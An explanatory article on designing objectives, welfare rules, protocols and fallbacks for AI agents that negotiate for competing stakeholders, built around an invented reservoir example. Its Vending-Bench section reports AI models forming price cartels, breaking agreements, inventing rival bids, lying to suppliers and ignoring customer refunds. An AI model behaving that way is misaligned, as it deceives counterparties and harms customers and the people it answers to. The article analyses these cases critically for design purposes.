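# Designing objectives and conflict-resolution rules for AI agents that negotiate for competing stakeholders

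## What has to be designed, with an example

Automated negotiation is the use of software agents to reach agreements for people or organisations that want different things. An AI agent here is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that can exchange messages, make and accept offers, and commit the party it acts for. The subject draws on bargaining theory, which studies how parties divide a benefit they can only obtain together, and social-choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Both fields usually take the parties' preferences as given. With AI agents, somebody has to write down what each party's representative pursues, so part of what economists take as given has to be designed.

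Whoever does this designing is the planner: the person or body that sets the agents' objectives and the rules under which they negotiate. The parties whose interests the outcome affects are the stakeholders, and a stakeholder for whom an agent acts is that agent's client. A planner has four things to settle:

1. the objective of each agent, meaning what it tries to achieve and for whom;
2. the rule that combines the stakeholders' interests into a judgement about which outcome is best for the group;
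3. the procedure by which the agents settle a conflict;
4. the outcome that follows if the procedure fails.

Companies and individuals already use AI agents to negotiate for them. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents struck 186 deals over employees' real belongings. The main message standards, A2A (for agents dealing with other agents) and MCP (for agents using tools and data), specify how messages travel. Albayaydh and Zhao point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) that neither standard guarantees an efficient or fair result.

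### A reservoir with three claimants

The following example and its numbers are invented. A city water utility, a group of farmers and a river conservation body depend on the same reservoir and must agree on one of four plans for storing and releasing its water. Each has an agent, and a regional water authority acts as planner. Plan A keeps most of the water for the city and the farmers. Plan B is a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Plan C releases the most water to the river, and plan D puts irrigation well ahead of the city.

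| Plan | City | Farmers | River | Gains over the fallback (city, farmers, river) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 70, 50, 10 |
| B | 65 | 60 | 40 | 45, 40, 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 48 | 30, 30, 38 |
| D | 30 | 85 | 45 | 10, 65, 35 |
| No agreement (fallback) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each number in the three middle columns is a utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for one stakeholder. The river column holds the conservation body's ratings, since a river cannot rate outcomes. Fifty points in the city's column do not necessarily represent the same benefit as 50 in the farmers'. This matters a great deal for the concepts below that add or compare numbers across columns, but not for those that compare a stakeholder's numbers only with each other.

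The feasible outcomes are the ones the parties could bring about by agreeing, in this case the four plans. The fallback, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what each stakeholder gets if there is no agreement. Here its utility is 20 for the city, 20 for the farmers and 10 for the conservation body. Stakeholder *i*'s gain from plan *x* is *u*ᵢ(*x*) − *d*ᵢ, its utility from the plan minus its utility at the fallback. Under plan A, the city gains 90 − 20 = 70 points and the conservation body gains 20 − 10 = 10.

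### Two tests that all four plans pass

An agreement is individually rational if it leaves no stakeholder below its fallback, meaning that no gain is negative. All four plans qualify, since the smallest gain in the table is 10 points, which the conservation body gets from A and the city gets from D.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no feasible alternative makes one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. All four plans also pass this test. A is the city's favourite, D the farmers' and C the conservation body's, so moving away from any of these plans lowers the score of the stakeholder who prefers it. Moving away from B also makes someone worse off. The conservation body would lose 20 points under A, the city would lose 15 and the farmers 10 under C, and the city would lose 35 under D.

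The tests can rule out wasteful plans and plans that some stakeholder should refuse. A fifth plan worth (60, 55, 35) would fail on Pareto-efficiency, because B is better for all three stakeholders. A plan worth (95, 80, 5) would be Pareto-efficient but would leave the conservation body 5 points below its fallback, so its agent would have good reason to walk away. The tests cannot settle the choice among the remaining plans, because neither measures whether one stakeholder's gain justifies another's loss. Going from A to C gives the conservation body 28 more points, but the city loses 40 and the farmers lose 20, and somebody has to judge whether that trade is worth making.

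A welfare function makes that judgement explicit by combining all the stakeholders' utilities into one score for the group, so that the planner can rank the plans. The choice of formula affects which plan ranks first. Adding the utilities puts A first with 180 points, multiplying the gains (the Nash product) puts B first, and ranking the plans by whoever does worst under each puts C first.

The word "efficient" can mislead here. Albayaydh and Zhao follow a common usage in mechanism design, the branch of economics that constructs rules for self-interested parties, and call an outcome efficient when it maximises the sum of everyone's valuations. They score any other outcome by its share of that maximum. In the reservoir example, A scores 1, B 165/180 or about 0.92, D about 0.89 and C about 0.82, although all four are Pareto-efficient. This definition of efficiency already includes a welfare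 function, the simple sum of valuations, so a planner who adopts it as a neutral technical target has decided, possibly without noticing, how to weigh the city against the river.

### Why one good decision does not rescue the others

The first things to design are the agents' objectives. Suppose the conservation body instructs its agent on the total volume of water released over the year but forgets to mention summer flow, which the fish depend on. The agent concludes that plan A is worth 60 to its client, when the true figure is 20. It will then argue, perhaps very skilfully, for the plan that serves its client worst. No welfare function or negotiating rules applied later will reveal the error, because they all use the number the agent supplies.

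Something like this happened in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat about their reading with the company's model, Claude. An agent then traded on their behalf for a book they would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, and perhaps it is, but a random ranking would agree on about half. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. The participants were friendly colleagues swapping books, and the company that makes the model ran the study, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a water dispute. But there too, competent bargaining probably cannot make up for information missing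 from the objective.

Suppose that all three agents have perfect instructions. They know that the city does best under A, the farmers under D and the conservation body under C. Together they can describe the conflict exactly, but however accurate they are about each client, they still need the combining rule to determine what is best for the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the related worry that behavioural quirks harmless in a single agent might compound into results that nobody wanted. Inspecting the agents one at a time would not reveal this.

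The negotiation protocol can keep agents from reaching the plan that a good combining rule selects. A protocol sets who may propose, accept, refuse or disclose what, and when the negotiation ends. Suppose one agent makes a single offer, and the fallback applies unless both others accept. Assume also that each agent cares only about its own client and knows the table. If the city's agent makes the offer, it proposes A, and the others accept because A gives the farmers 70 rather than the fallback's 20, and the conservation body 20 rather than 10. If the farmers' agent makes the offer, the result is D, and if the conservation body's agent does, the result is C. B is never the result, so a water authority that had good reasons to judge B the best plan for the group would not get it if it chose this protocol for its speed.

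A sound protocol is not enough either, because agents may not behave as the theory expects. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions whose rules make honest bidding each bidder's best strategy, with 30 trials for each of two language models. One model bid its exact valuation every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials. The item still went to the right bidder in both sets of auctions, but a planner who relied on truthful bids for another purpose would have had a problem with the second model.

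The last thing to design is the fallback, which is easy to overlook. Changing it can change which plans are acceptable, even when the plans, objectives, welfare function and protocol stay the same. If the conservation body's fallback rises from 10 to 25, say because a court would order a minimum river flow if talks collapsed, plan A is no longer individually rational. If instead the conservation body's fallback stays at 10 and the city's rises from 20 to 70, A becomes the only plan the city's agent has reason to accept, since B, C and D offer it 65, 50 and 30.

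### One agent each, or one agent for all

So far, each stakeholder has had its own agent. The water authority could instead give all three a single shared agent, which would change what the four decisions involve.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, sketch a case with separate agents. Two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One cares most about the beach and the other about public transport, and each has an assistant that knows these preferences and whatever else its user has asked for. The assistants bargain through a booking agent. One of them yields, and receives compensation in a virtual currency that it can spend on a request its user cares about more. (Payments like this enlarge the set of feasible outcomes. The reservoir example has none.)

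An agent with only one client can focus on that client's interests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent handling a bill dispute or a purchase for one user must stay loyal to that user, even when the other party flatters it, applies pressure or invents urgency to get concessions the user never authorised. Developers have not settled how much room this loyalty leaves for fairness to the other side. Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people.

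If all the agents are loyal in this way, none of them works out what is best for the group. The planner can pursue the group's interest only through the protocol and the fallback, and the result also depends on how well each agent bargains. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. The city might then end up with plan A because it could afford the better model, a factor that no welfare function includes. Tomašev and colleagues argue for designing the rules of markets where such agents negotiate before those markets develop without any.

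Using separate agents also raises the question of who can settle a dispute. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that answer to different people, uses the term "principal" for whoever an agent is accountable to. If all the agents answer to one principal, that principal can settle any dispute. If they answer to several, and none has authority over the others' agents, the principals can resolve a dispute only by agreeing, following a policy they accepted beforehand, or going to an arbiter they have all accepted. Their agents may also follow different safety policies, and some may have reason to misreport. The city, the farmers and the conservation body are in this position, so the water authority can impose a plan on them only if they, or the law, gave it that power before the dispute began.

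When one agent serves everybody, its objective is also the combining rule, because it has to weigh all its clients' interests together. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes an AI system that maximises a joint objective for a client and the client's wealth manager. A weight sets how far each decision favours one or the other. Legal requirements, the client's mandate and rules about evidence exclude some options before any weighing starts. In the reservoir example, a shared agent that adds utilities with equal weights picks A. If the planner counts the conservation body's points three times, the totals for A, B, C and D become 220, 245, 244 and 250, and the agent picks D.

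When both sides share an agent, neither has the advantage of a better negotiator, but telling the agent to be loyal to its client gives it little guidance. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* gives the example of an HR agent that mediates between two employees. Unless that agent really serves the employer, it cannot work out from a loyalty instruction which employee to favour.

Stakeholders who share an agent still need the procedure, because the agent has to learn the utilities from somebody. Suppose the agent weighs everyone equally, and the conservation body guesses this and reports 100 for plan C and 0 for the other three. The totals become 160, 125, 200 and 115. The agent picks C, which gives the conservation body 48 points instead of the 20 it would have received by reporting honestly.

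## Writing the objective of each agent

The utilities in the reservoir table have to come from somewhere. Nobody who runs a city's water supply thinks of plan B as "65". The managers know how much water the city uses in a dry August and what it costs to pump more from further away, and the planner has to turn that knowledge into numbers that let an agent compare any two offers. The usual method breaks each outcome down into issues, scores the issues separately and adds up the scores. It has five steps:

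1. List the issues, meaning the things that the negotiation can settle in different ways and that the client cares about.
2. Score each outcome on each issue, for instance from 0 for the worst result to 100 for the best.
3. Give each issue a weight that reflects how much the client cares about the whole distance from its worst result to its best.
4. Score the fallback on the same issues with the same weights.
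5. Set apart the hard limits, the things that the agent may not give up at any price.

### Adding up the issues

The first three steps produce an additive utility function:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*v*ₘ(*x*)

Here *v*ⱼ(*x*) is the score of outcome *x* on issue *j*, *w*ⱼ is the weight of that issue, and the weights sum to 1. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), a study of language-model negotiators, uses the same form. It gives each party a weight and an evaluation function for each issue, and the function records how the party's satisfaction changes from option to option. The function does not have to be linear. A river benefits from more water only up to the point where it floods, so the conservation body's score for spring flow should rise and then fall.

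Suppose the city cares about two issues, the volume and cost of the water it receives. A high cost score means a low cost. With a weight of 0.6 on volume and 0.4 on cost, plan A is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 90, and the values of the other outcomes also match the original table. The last column shows the values if somebody swaps the two weights by mistake.

| Outcome | Volume score | Cost score | Utility with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Utility with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
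|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 90 | 85 |
| B | 75 | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| No agreement | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Swapping the weights lowers plan D's score to 20 and raises the fallback's to 30, so the agent refuses a plan its client would accept. If D is the only plan on offer, the talks fail and the city misses out on the 10 points it would have gained.

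This mistake is hard to spot because a planner who tests the agent by asking it to rank the four plans will find nothing wrong. On both issues, A is better than B, B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as D, so the agent ranks them A, B, C, D whatever the weights are. Weights matter only when each option is better on a different issue. Here that is true only of D and the fallback of no agreement, because D delivers more water but the fallback is cheaper. D is the better of the two only if volume has a weight above 0.5.

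The planner should score the fallback as carefully as the plans. If nobody asks the city what the fallback is worth and the planner leaves it at zero, the agent would accept a plan that scores 20 on volume and 10 on cost. That plan is worth 16 to the city, but the city would get 20 by walking away.

### Finding the weights

A weight can be interpreted only alongside the range it applies to. Suppose volume is scored from 0 at 20 million cubic metres a year to 100 at 60 million, and cost from 0 at $10 million a year to 100 at $2 million. With weights of 0.6 for volume and 0.4 for cost, an extra million cubic metres adds 1.5 points and a saving of $1 million adds 5, so the city would pay up to $300,000 for another million cubic metres.

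Now someone adds an expensive tunnel to the options and stretches the cost scale so that 0 stands for $18 million. If the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, a saving of $1 million is worth only 2.5 points, and the agent will pay $600,000 for the same water, even though the city's preferences have not changed. To restore the original trade-off, the planner would have to change the weights to about 0.43 for volume and 0.57 for cost.

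This is why it is better to ask about specific ranges than to ask "How important is cost to you?" For example, an analyst could ask the city, "Starting from 20 million cubic metres at $10 million, how much would you value cutting the cost to $2 million, compared with raising the supply to 60 million cubic metres?" If the city values the saving two-thirds as much as the extra water, the weights are 0.6 for supply and 0.4 for cost. Decision analysts call this swing weighting.

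Some clients cannot answer that question, but nearly everyone can choose between two concrete options, and each choice narrows down the weights. If the city prefers D to no agreement, its weight on volume is above 0.5. If it also prefers an option that scores 20 on volume and 100 on cost to one that scores 70 on volume and 0 on cost, its weight on volume is below two-thirds. Together, these answers put D's gain over the fallback between 0 and 17 points. That range is enough for an agent deciding whether to accept D, but probably too wide for a group rule that needs the size of the gain.

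*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this procedure on 80 people from MultiPref, a collection of human ratings of language-model answers. Each person had scored the answers on several criteria and chosen between them. The procedure starts with every set of weights that sums to 1 and gives each criterion at least 0.01. It then takes one, two, four or eight of a person's early choices in which each answer was better on at least one criterion, and discards every set of weights that contradicts those choices.

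Sometimes no set of weights fits all of a client's answers. If the city preferred D to no agreement and later preferred an option scoring 0 on volume and 60 on cost to one scoring 60 on volume and 0 on cost, its weight on volume would have to be both above and below 0.5. Someone may have answered carelessly, or there may be no additive function that describes what the client wants, because the value of one issue depends on another. For example, fish need both enough summer flow and cool water. With equal weights, an additive function gives 50 points out of 100 to a plan with perfect flow and lethally warm water, as if half the benefit remained. The planner can fix this by merging the two issues into one, such as the number of summer days on which the river is fit for fish.

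Weights that remain after the questions can still mispredict later choices, and *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* concludes that they need a separate check. A result from a second dataset, HUMAINE, suggests where to concentrate that check. Choosing the answer that was at least as good on every criterion was wrong in 0.87% of about 22,400 clear-cut comparisons. The error rate was 3.87% in 723 further comparisons that the procedure also decided. Both rates are low. By analogy, though, an agent can probably act alone when one offer is better on every issue, and has more reason to ask its client when the answer depends on the weights.

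The planner must also give the agent its weights, and with a language model this can be done in words. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models negotiate vehicle sales, and each model's instructions sort its issues into three tiers. An issue is "critical" if its weight is above 0.6, "important" if it is above 0.3, and "flexible" otherwise. The sample seller is instructed to fight hard for a high price, push for a low trade-in value and late delivery, and use colour and accessories as bargaining chips, and also to maximise the weighted sum.

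Labels like these are easy for a model to follow, but they discard information. Under these thresholds, both of the city's issues would be "important", and swapping their weights would not change that. An agent with only the labels could not work out whether to accept D. A planner can avoid this by keeping the numbers in a small program that the agent runs on every offer, and using the language model for the conversation.

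### Hard limits

With an additive function, a high score on one issue can make up for a low score on any other. Suppose the city needs 40 million cubic metres a year to keep its taps running. A plan that delivers 30 million at the lowest possible cost scores 25 on volume and 100 on cost, for a total of 55. The agent would prefer it to plan C, which delivers the 40 million. The obvious remedy is a hard limit, under which the agent discards any offer below 40 million cubic metres before scoring it.

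A hard limit can make the agent reject an offer that is better than no agreement. Without an agreement, the city gets only 20 million cubic metres, at $6 million a year. If somebody offers 30 million at $2 million, an agent with the hard limit refuses, and the city ends up with less water at three times the price. The planner would do better to make the volume score fall steeply below 40 million, so that the agent treats any shortage as very bad but still prefers a small one to a large one.

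Hard limits suit actions that the client can always avoid by walking away, such as signing an unlawful contract, spending more than its budget, disclosing confidential data or lying about a rival offer. But every limit removes possible agreements, so the planner should ask whether the client would rather have no deal than break it.

A recent bond trade shows how companies set limits for their agents. Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft had their agents negotiate the price of a US Treasury trade, which the companies billed as the first of its kind, according to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*. Microsoft's treasury department told its agent the boundaries of a satisfactory transaction. BNY determined what the agents could do and whom they could deal with, and its system let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same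 way. People approved the trade before it went through. A Treasury trade is an easy case because anyone can check the result against a market price, whereas a living river has no market price.

The client also needs a way to authorise these limits. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a Financial Times report, sourced to a person close to Anthropic, that the company has explored having users sign a document much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. The same source said Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its client during a negotiation. Frequent checks would let the planner write fewer limits in advance but would take more of the client's time.

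### Project Swap

Most clients will not sit through an afternoon of questions about cost ranges. Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, shows how an agent performs when its client spends about five minutes on them. According to Colliander, 201 people took part. Anthropic turned an intake interview into each agent's instructions, as it had in its earlier Project Deal.

Ten books make 45 pairs. The agents' rankings agreed with their clients' on 61% of pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly and 18 incorrectly. With that many errors, an agent will sometimes trade away a book its client would have loved for one the client will never open, and count the trade as a success.

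Anthropic then repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to also make sure that everybody got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku, the company's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

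The agents' main weakness was how little they knew about their clients, so a planner should probably spend most of the available time finding out what the client wants and little of it on the agent's attitude. However, the result about attitude may not apply to other kinds of negotiation, because people who swap books have no price to push down and a ruthless agent therefore has little chance to act ruthlessly. In more than 180,000 other negotiations, over matters such as jobs and rents, warm agents consistently outperformed cold ones, Colliander reports. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, ran those negotiations.

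The Project Swap report compares AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The ranking of ten books is such a test, and the water authority could copy it with ten invented plans. To detect the swapped weights, those plans should include pairs in which one is cheaper and the other delivers more water, and the client should rank the fallback along with them.

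### Should an agent care about the other parties?

So far the city's agent has cared only about the city. The planner could also give it some concern for how the farmers and the river fare. A well-known formula for this comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, whose *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) tried to explain why people in experiments turn down unequal splits of money even when refusing costs them something. For *n* parties, party *i*'s adjusted utility is

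*V*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − [αᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other parties *j*. Alpha (α) measures how much the party dislikes being behind the others, and beta (β) how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than alpha, since people usually mind being behind more.

Under plan A, the city is 20 points ahead of the farmers and 70 ahead of the river. Its average lead is 45, so the plan is worth 90 − 45β. Under plan B, its leads are 5 and 25, with an average of 15, so the plan is worth 65 − 15β. The agent switches from A to B when 30β exceeds 25, or when β is above about 0.83. The highest β that Fehr and Schmidt used to describe the people in their experiments was 0.6, and an agent with that value would still argue for A.

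The formula also subtracts one stakeholder's utility from another's. Fehr and Schmidt applied it to sums of money, which are measured in the same unit for everyone. If the conservation body had rated the plans from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 100, its scores for A and B would be 10 and 20, and the city's average leads would be 50 and 25. The agent would then need a beta above 1 to prefer B, which the theory does not allow, even though the plans would affect the river in the same way.

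One objection to fair-minded agents is that other parties can exploit them. A city agent with a beta of 0.7 prefers A, which it values at 58.5, to B, which it values at 54.5. If the conservation body's agent claims that A is worth 0 to its client instead of 20, the city's average lead under A becomes 55 and A's adjusted value falls to 51.5. The city's agent then switches to B, and its client loses 25 points because the other agent exaggerated its client's hardship. Agents that care only about their own client are immune to this particular trick because they ignore other parties' hardships.

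Alpha can also hurt the client. If alpha and beta are both 0.5, the city's agent values plan D at only 12.5, because D puts the farmers far ahead, and values the fallback at 17.5. The agent would therefore choose no agreement over D, even though the city would gain 10 points from D.

A different objection applies when the planner has a rule for the whole group: adjusting one agent's utilities can change the group's choice even when that agent still prefers the original option. Suppose the water authority adds up the three utilities, which puts A first with 180 and B second with 165. If the city's agent reports its adjusted utilities, with alpha and beta both at 0.6, it still puts A ahead of B, by 63 to 56. But the authority's totals become 153 for A and 156 for B, so the authority picks B.

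The river's interests have counted twice, once in the conservation body's numbers and again through the city's agent. B may well be the better plan, but if the authority thinks so, it should give the river more weight where all three parties can see and dispute it. As it is, the decision depends on a setting inside one party's agent, and the authority cannot tell how much of the 63 reflects the city's need for water and how much reflects its discomfort at being ahead.

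One reply is that some clients do care about others. The city's residents may want fish in the river, and ignoring that would misrepresent them. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, about one's own life, from external preferences, about what other people should get, and argued that counting the external ones amounts to double counting. Not everyone accepts this, and a wish to fish in a clean river is personal under any definition. The planner can make the city's wish visible by listing river health as one of the city's issues, with its own weight, and then decide whether the group rule should count it.

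The objections seem strong enough to keep concern for the other parties out of the agents' objectives wherever a group rule already weighs everyone's interests. An open market has no such rule, so a client who wants the other side treated decently must rely on its own agent. Limits on conduct, such as a ban on lying, are probably safer there than a positive beta, which a rival could exploit by exaggerating its needs.

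### What a profit-only objective produced

The San Francisco start-up Andon Labs has tested how language models behave when they are scored only on their final bank balance. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

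Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the Arena in July 2026. They knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. According to the trade magazine Vending Times, the models began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy street. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler to its competitors and put pressure on their prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, adds that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

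Press accounts disagree about how well this paid. Vending Times and TechRepublic both say Opus 5 won the competition with an average balance of about $11,182. TechFeed, a Japanese aggregator summarising a RuntimeWire article, reports that Opus 5 averaged this over five solo runs. It says that in the competition Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi third with about $3,200. TechFeed's version is more specific and probably right. If so, the model that broke the most promises did not win, but one round among three models is far too little to show that honesty is more profitable.

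The model's safety ratings would not have led a buyer to expect this behaviour. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Comparing models suggests that the objective was not the only cause. Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May with the same aim of maximising its balance, still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instance of the deception that earlier models had shown, though the model also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to earlier behaviour in the next model tested, Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion, and in Andon Labs'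 other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

A planner who writes "maximise profit" is therefore relying on the model's training to supply every restriction the objective leaves out. Opus 4.8 supplied more of these restrictions than Fable 5, and the planner may not know how the next version will behave until it has negotiated for someone. Writing the restrictions as hard limits at least puts them under the planner's control. However, comparing models that all pursue the same objective cannot show how well a model keeps to written limits when breaking them would be more profitable.

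TechRepublic stresses that these events took place in a simulation and do not prove that Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. A model might treat a simulated customer's refund less seriously than a real one. The result is still a reason for a company to test an agent before letting it set prices.

### Choosing an agent tougher than its client

A client can sometimes do better with an agent whose objective differs from its own, contrary to what we have assumed so far. In the single-offer protocol, the farmers' agent proposed plan D, and the city's agent accepted because 30 is better than 20. Suppose the city instead instructs its agent to refuse anything worth less than 40, and the farmers' agent knows this. Proposing D would now lead to no agreement. Of the plans the other two agents would accept, A is the best for the farmers, giving them 70 points. Under A, the city gets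 90 points instead of 30, while the farmers get 15 fewer than under D and the river gets 25 fewer.

Economists call this strategic delegation. The city gains by appointing an agent that would act against the city's own interest if offered D, because everyone knows this and so nobody offers D. Thomas Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength by handing the bargaining to an agent whose instructions are hard to change.

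The tactic depends on the other side knowing about the instruction and believing that the city will not withdraw it. The agent with the swapped weights also refuses D. If the farmers' agent knew about the mistake, it would propose A and the city would benefit. Otherwise, it would propose D and the city would end up with 20. Language-model agents cannot easily make such threats believable, because a client can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds and the other side usually cannot read those instructions.

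A counterpart might work out some of it from the agent's behaviour. The method in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* keeps a list of hypotheses about the opponent, each combining a set of weights with a set of evaluation functions. Every round, it re-estimates the opponent's preferences from the opponent's offers and, with a language model's help, from its messages. But the method assumes that an opponent lowers its target over time. An agent that never goes below 40 does not fit that assumption, and a single offer leaves no earlier rounds to learn from.

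The tactic also works badly when everybody uses it. Suppose the city's agent refuses anything below 60, the farmers' agent anything below 65 and the conservation body's agent anything below 35. The city's agent then accepts only A and B, the farmers' agent only A and D, and the conservation body's agent only B, C and D. No plan satisfies all three, so they fall back to 20, 20 and 10, although any of the four plans would have left everybody better off. None of these demands is extreme. The three could agree if any one client relaxed its demand enough, but each would prefer one of the others to do it.

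In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agent as itself a game. Each stakeholder picks a model, its instructions and its tools before any agent makes an offer, and how well that choice turns out depends on what the others pick. Madmon and Tennenholtz look for the Nash equilibrium of this game, a set of choices from which no stakeholder can gain by changing only its own.

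In Madmon and Tennenholtz's main example, two parties are about to bargain over a contract. Each can deploy a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Party 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards party 2. The numbers are hypothetical payoffs after costs, with party 1's first.

| | Party 1: strong model | Party 1: cheap model |
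|---|---|---|
| Party 2: strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Party 2: cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Party 2: strong model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Party 2: cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Party 1 earns more with the cheap model whatever party 2 does, and party 2 earns most with the cheap model and the tool whatever party 1 does. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would have earned more with strong models and no tool (3.91 and 4.23). This trap is harder to escape than the one in the reservoir example. The city would want to back down if it knew that the other two would not, but here neither party wants to change its choice even when it knows what the other has done.

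Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator should intervene at this stage, before the agents meet. The simplest intervention is to ban some choices. If a platform forbids the tool, both parties pick the cheap model and receive 4.62 and 3.85, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47. Party 2, however, would receive 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it would have no reason to agree to the ban unless party 1 shared some of its gain of 0.72. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a ban also requires control over the tools agents can reach and may keep out useful ones.

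A mediator can also promise payments. In another of their examples, two parties must choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose language, party 1 receives 5 and party 2 receives 3. If both choose the structured format, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, each loses 2. Without a mediator, they may fail to coordinate. The mediator promises a bonus worth 8 to any party that chooses language while the other does not. Language is then the better choice for each party whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays the bonus. Party 2 still receives less than party 1. If fairness matters more, the mediator can toss a coin to decide which format to recommend to both. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation when the other follows it, and each receives 4 on average.

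The water authority could apply the same thinking by giving all three parties the same model, or by forbidding them to instruct their agents to refuse plans that beat their fallbacks. Supplying the model is easy enough, but the ban would be much harder to enforce, even if the authority could read every agent's instructions. The city could replace its instruction to refuse anything below 40 with a claim that its fallback is worth 40, and its agent would turn down the same plans.

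## Choosing the rule that combines the stakeholders' interests

Even with accurate utilities from all three agents, the water authority still needs a rule for combining them. Most planners start by announcing goals, such as that nobody will lose out or that the weakest party will come first, rather than by choosing a formula. The authority can translate each announcement into a property that a rule either has or lacks, then eliminate the rules that lack any of these properties.

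### From announced values to properties

| What the planner announces | What the rule must do |
|---|---|
| Nobody ends up worse off | Never pick a plan that puts a stakeholder below its fallback (individual rationality) |
| We waste nothing | Never pick a plan when another is better for somebody and worse for nobody (Pareto efficiency) |
| Everybody has equal standing | Treat the numbers the same way whoever they belong to (symmetry) |
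| The worst-off come first | Rank plans by how the worst-off stakeholder does |
| It doesn't matter how anyone keeps score | Pick the same plan if one stakeholder's utilities all double, or all rise by 10 (scale invariance) |

Many planners who promise to put the worst-off first probably mean something milder. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) defines fairness as efficiency, impartiality and equity. Efficiency and impartiality match the second and third rows of the table. Equity is the Pigou-Dalton principle, which says that a plan improves when points move from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one, as long as the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them. A plan worth (70, 70, 40) would therefore beat plan A, worth (90, 70, 20), although both total 180.

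The last two announcements in the table contradict each other. Finding out who is worst off under plan A requires comparing the river's score of 20 with the city's 90. That comparison would be meaningless if the conservation body could multiply all its scores by ten without affecting anything. A planner who has promised both must drop one promise or find another way to identify the worst-off.

### Adding up, or looking at the lowest number

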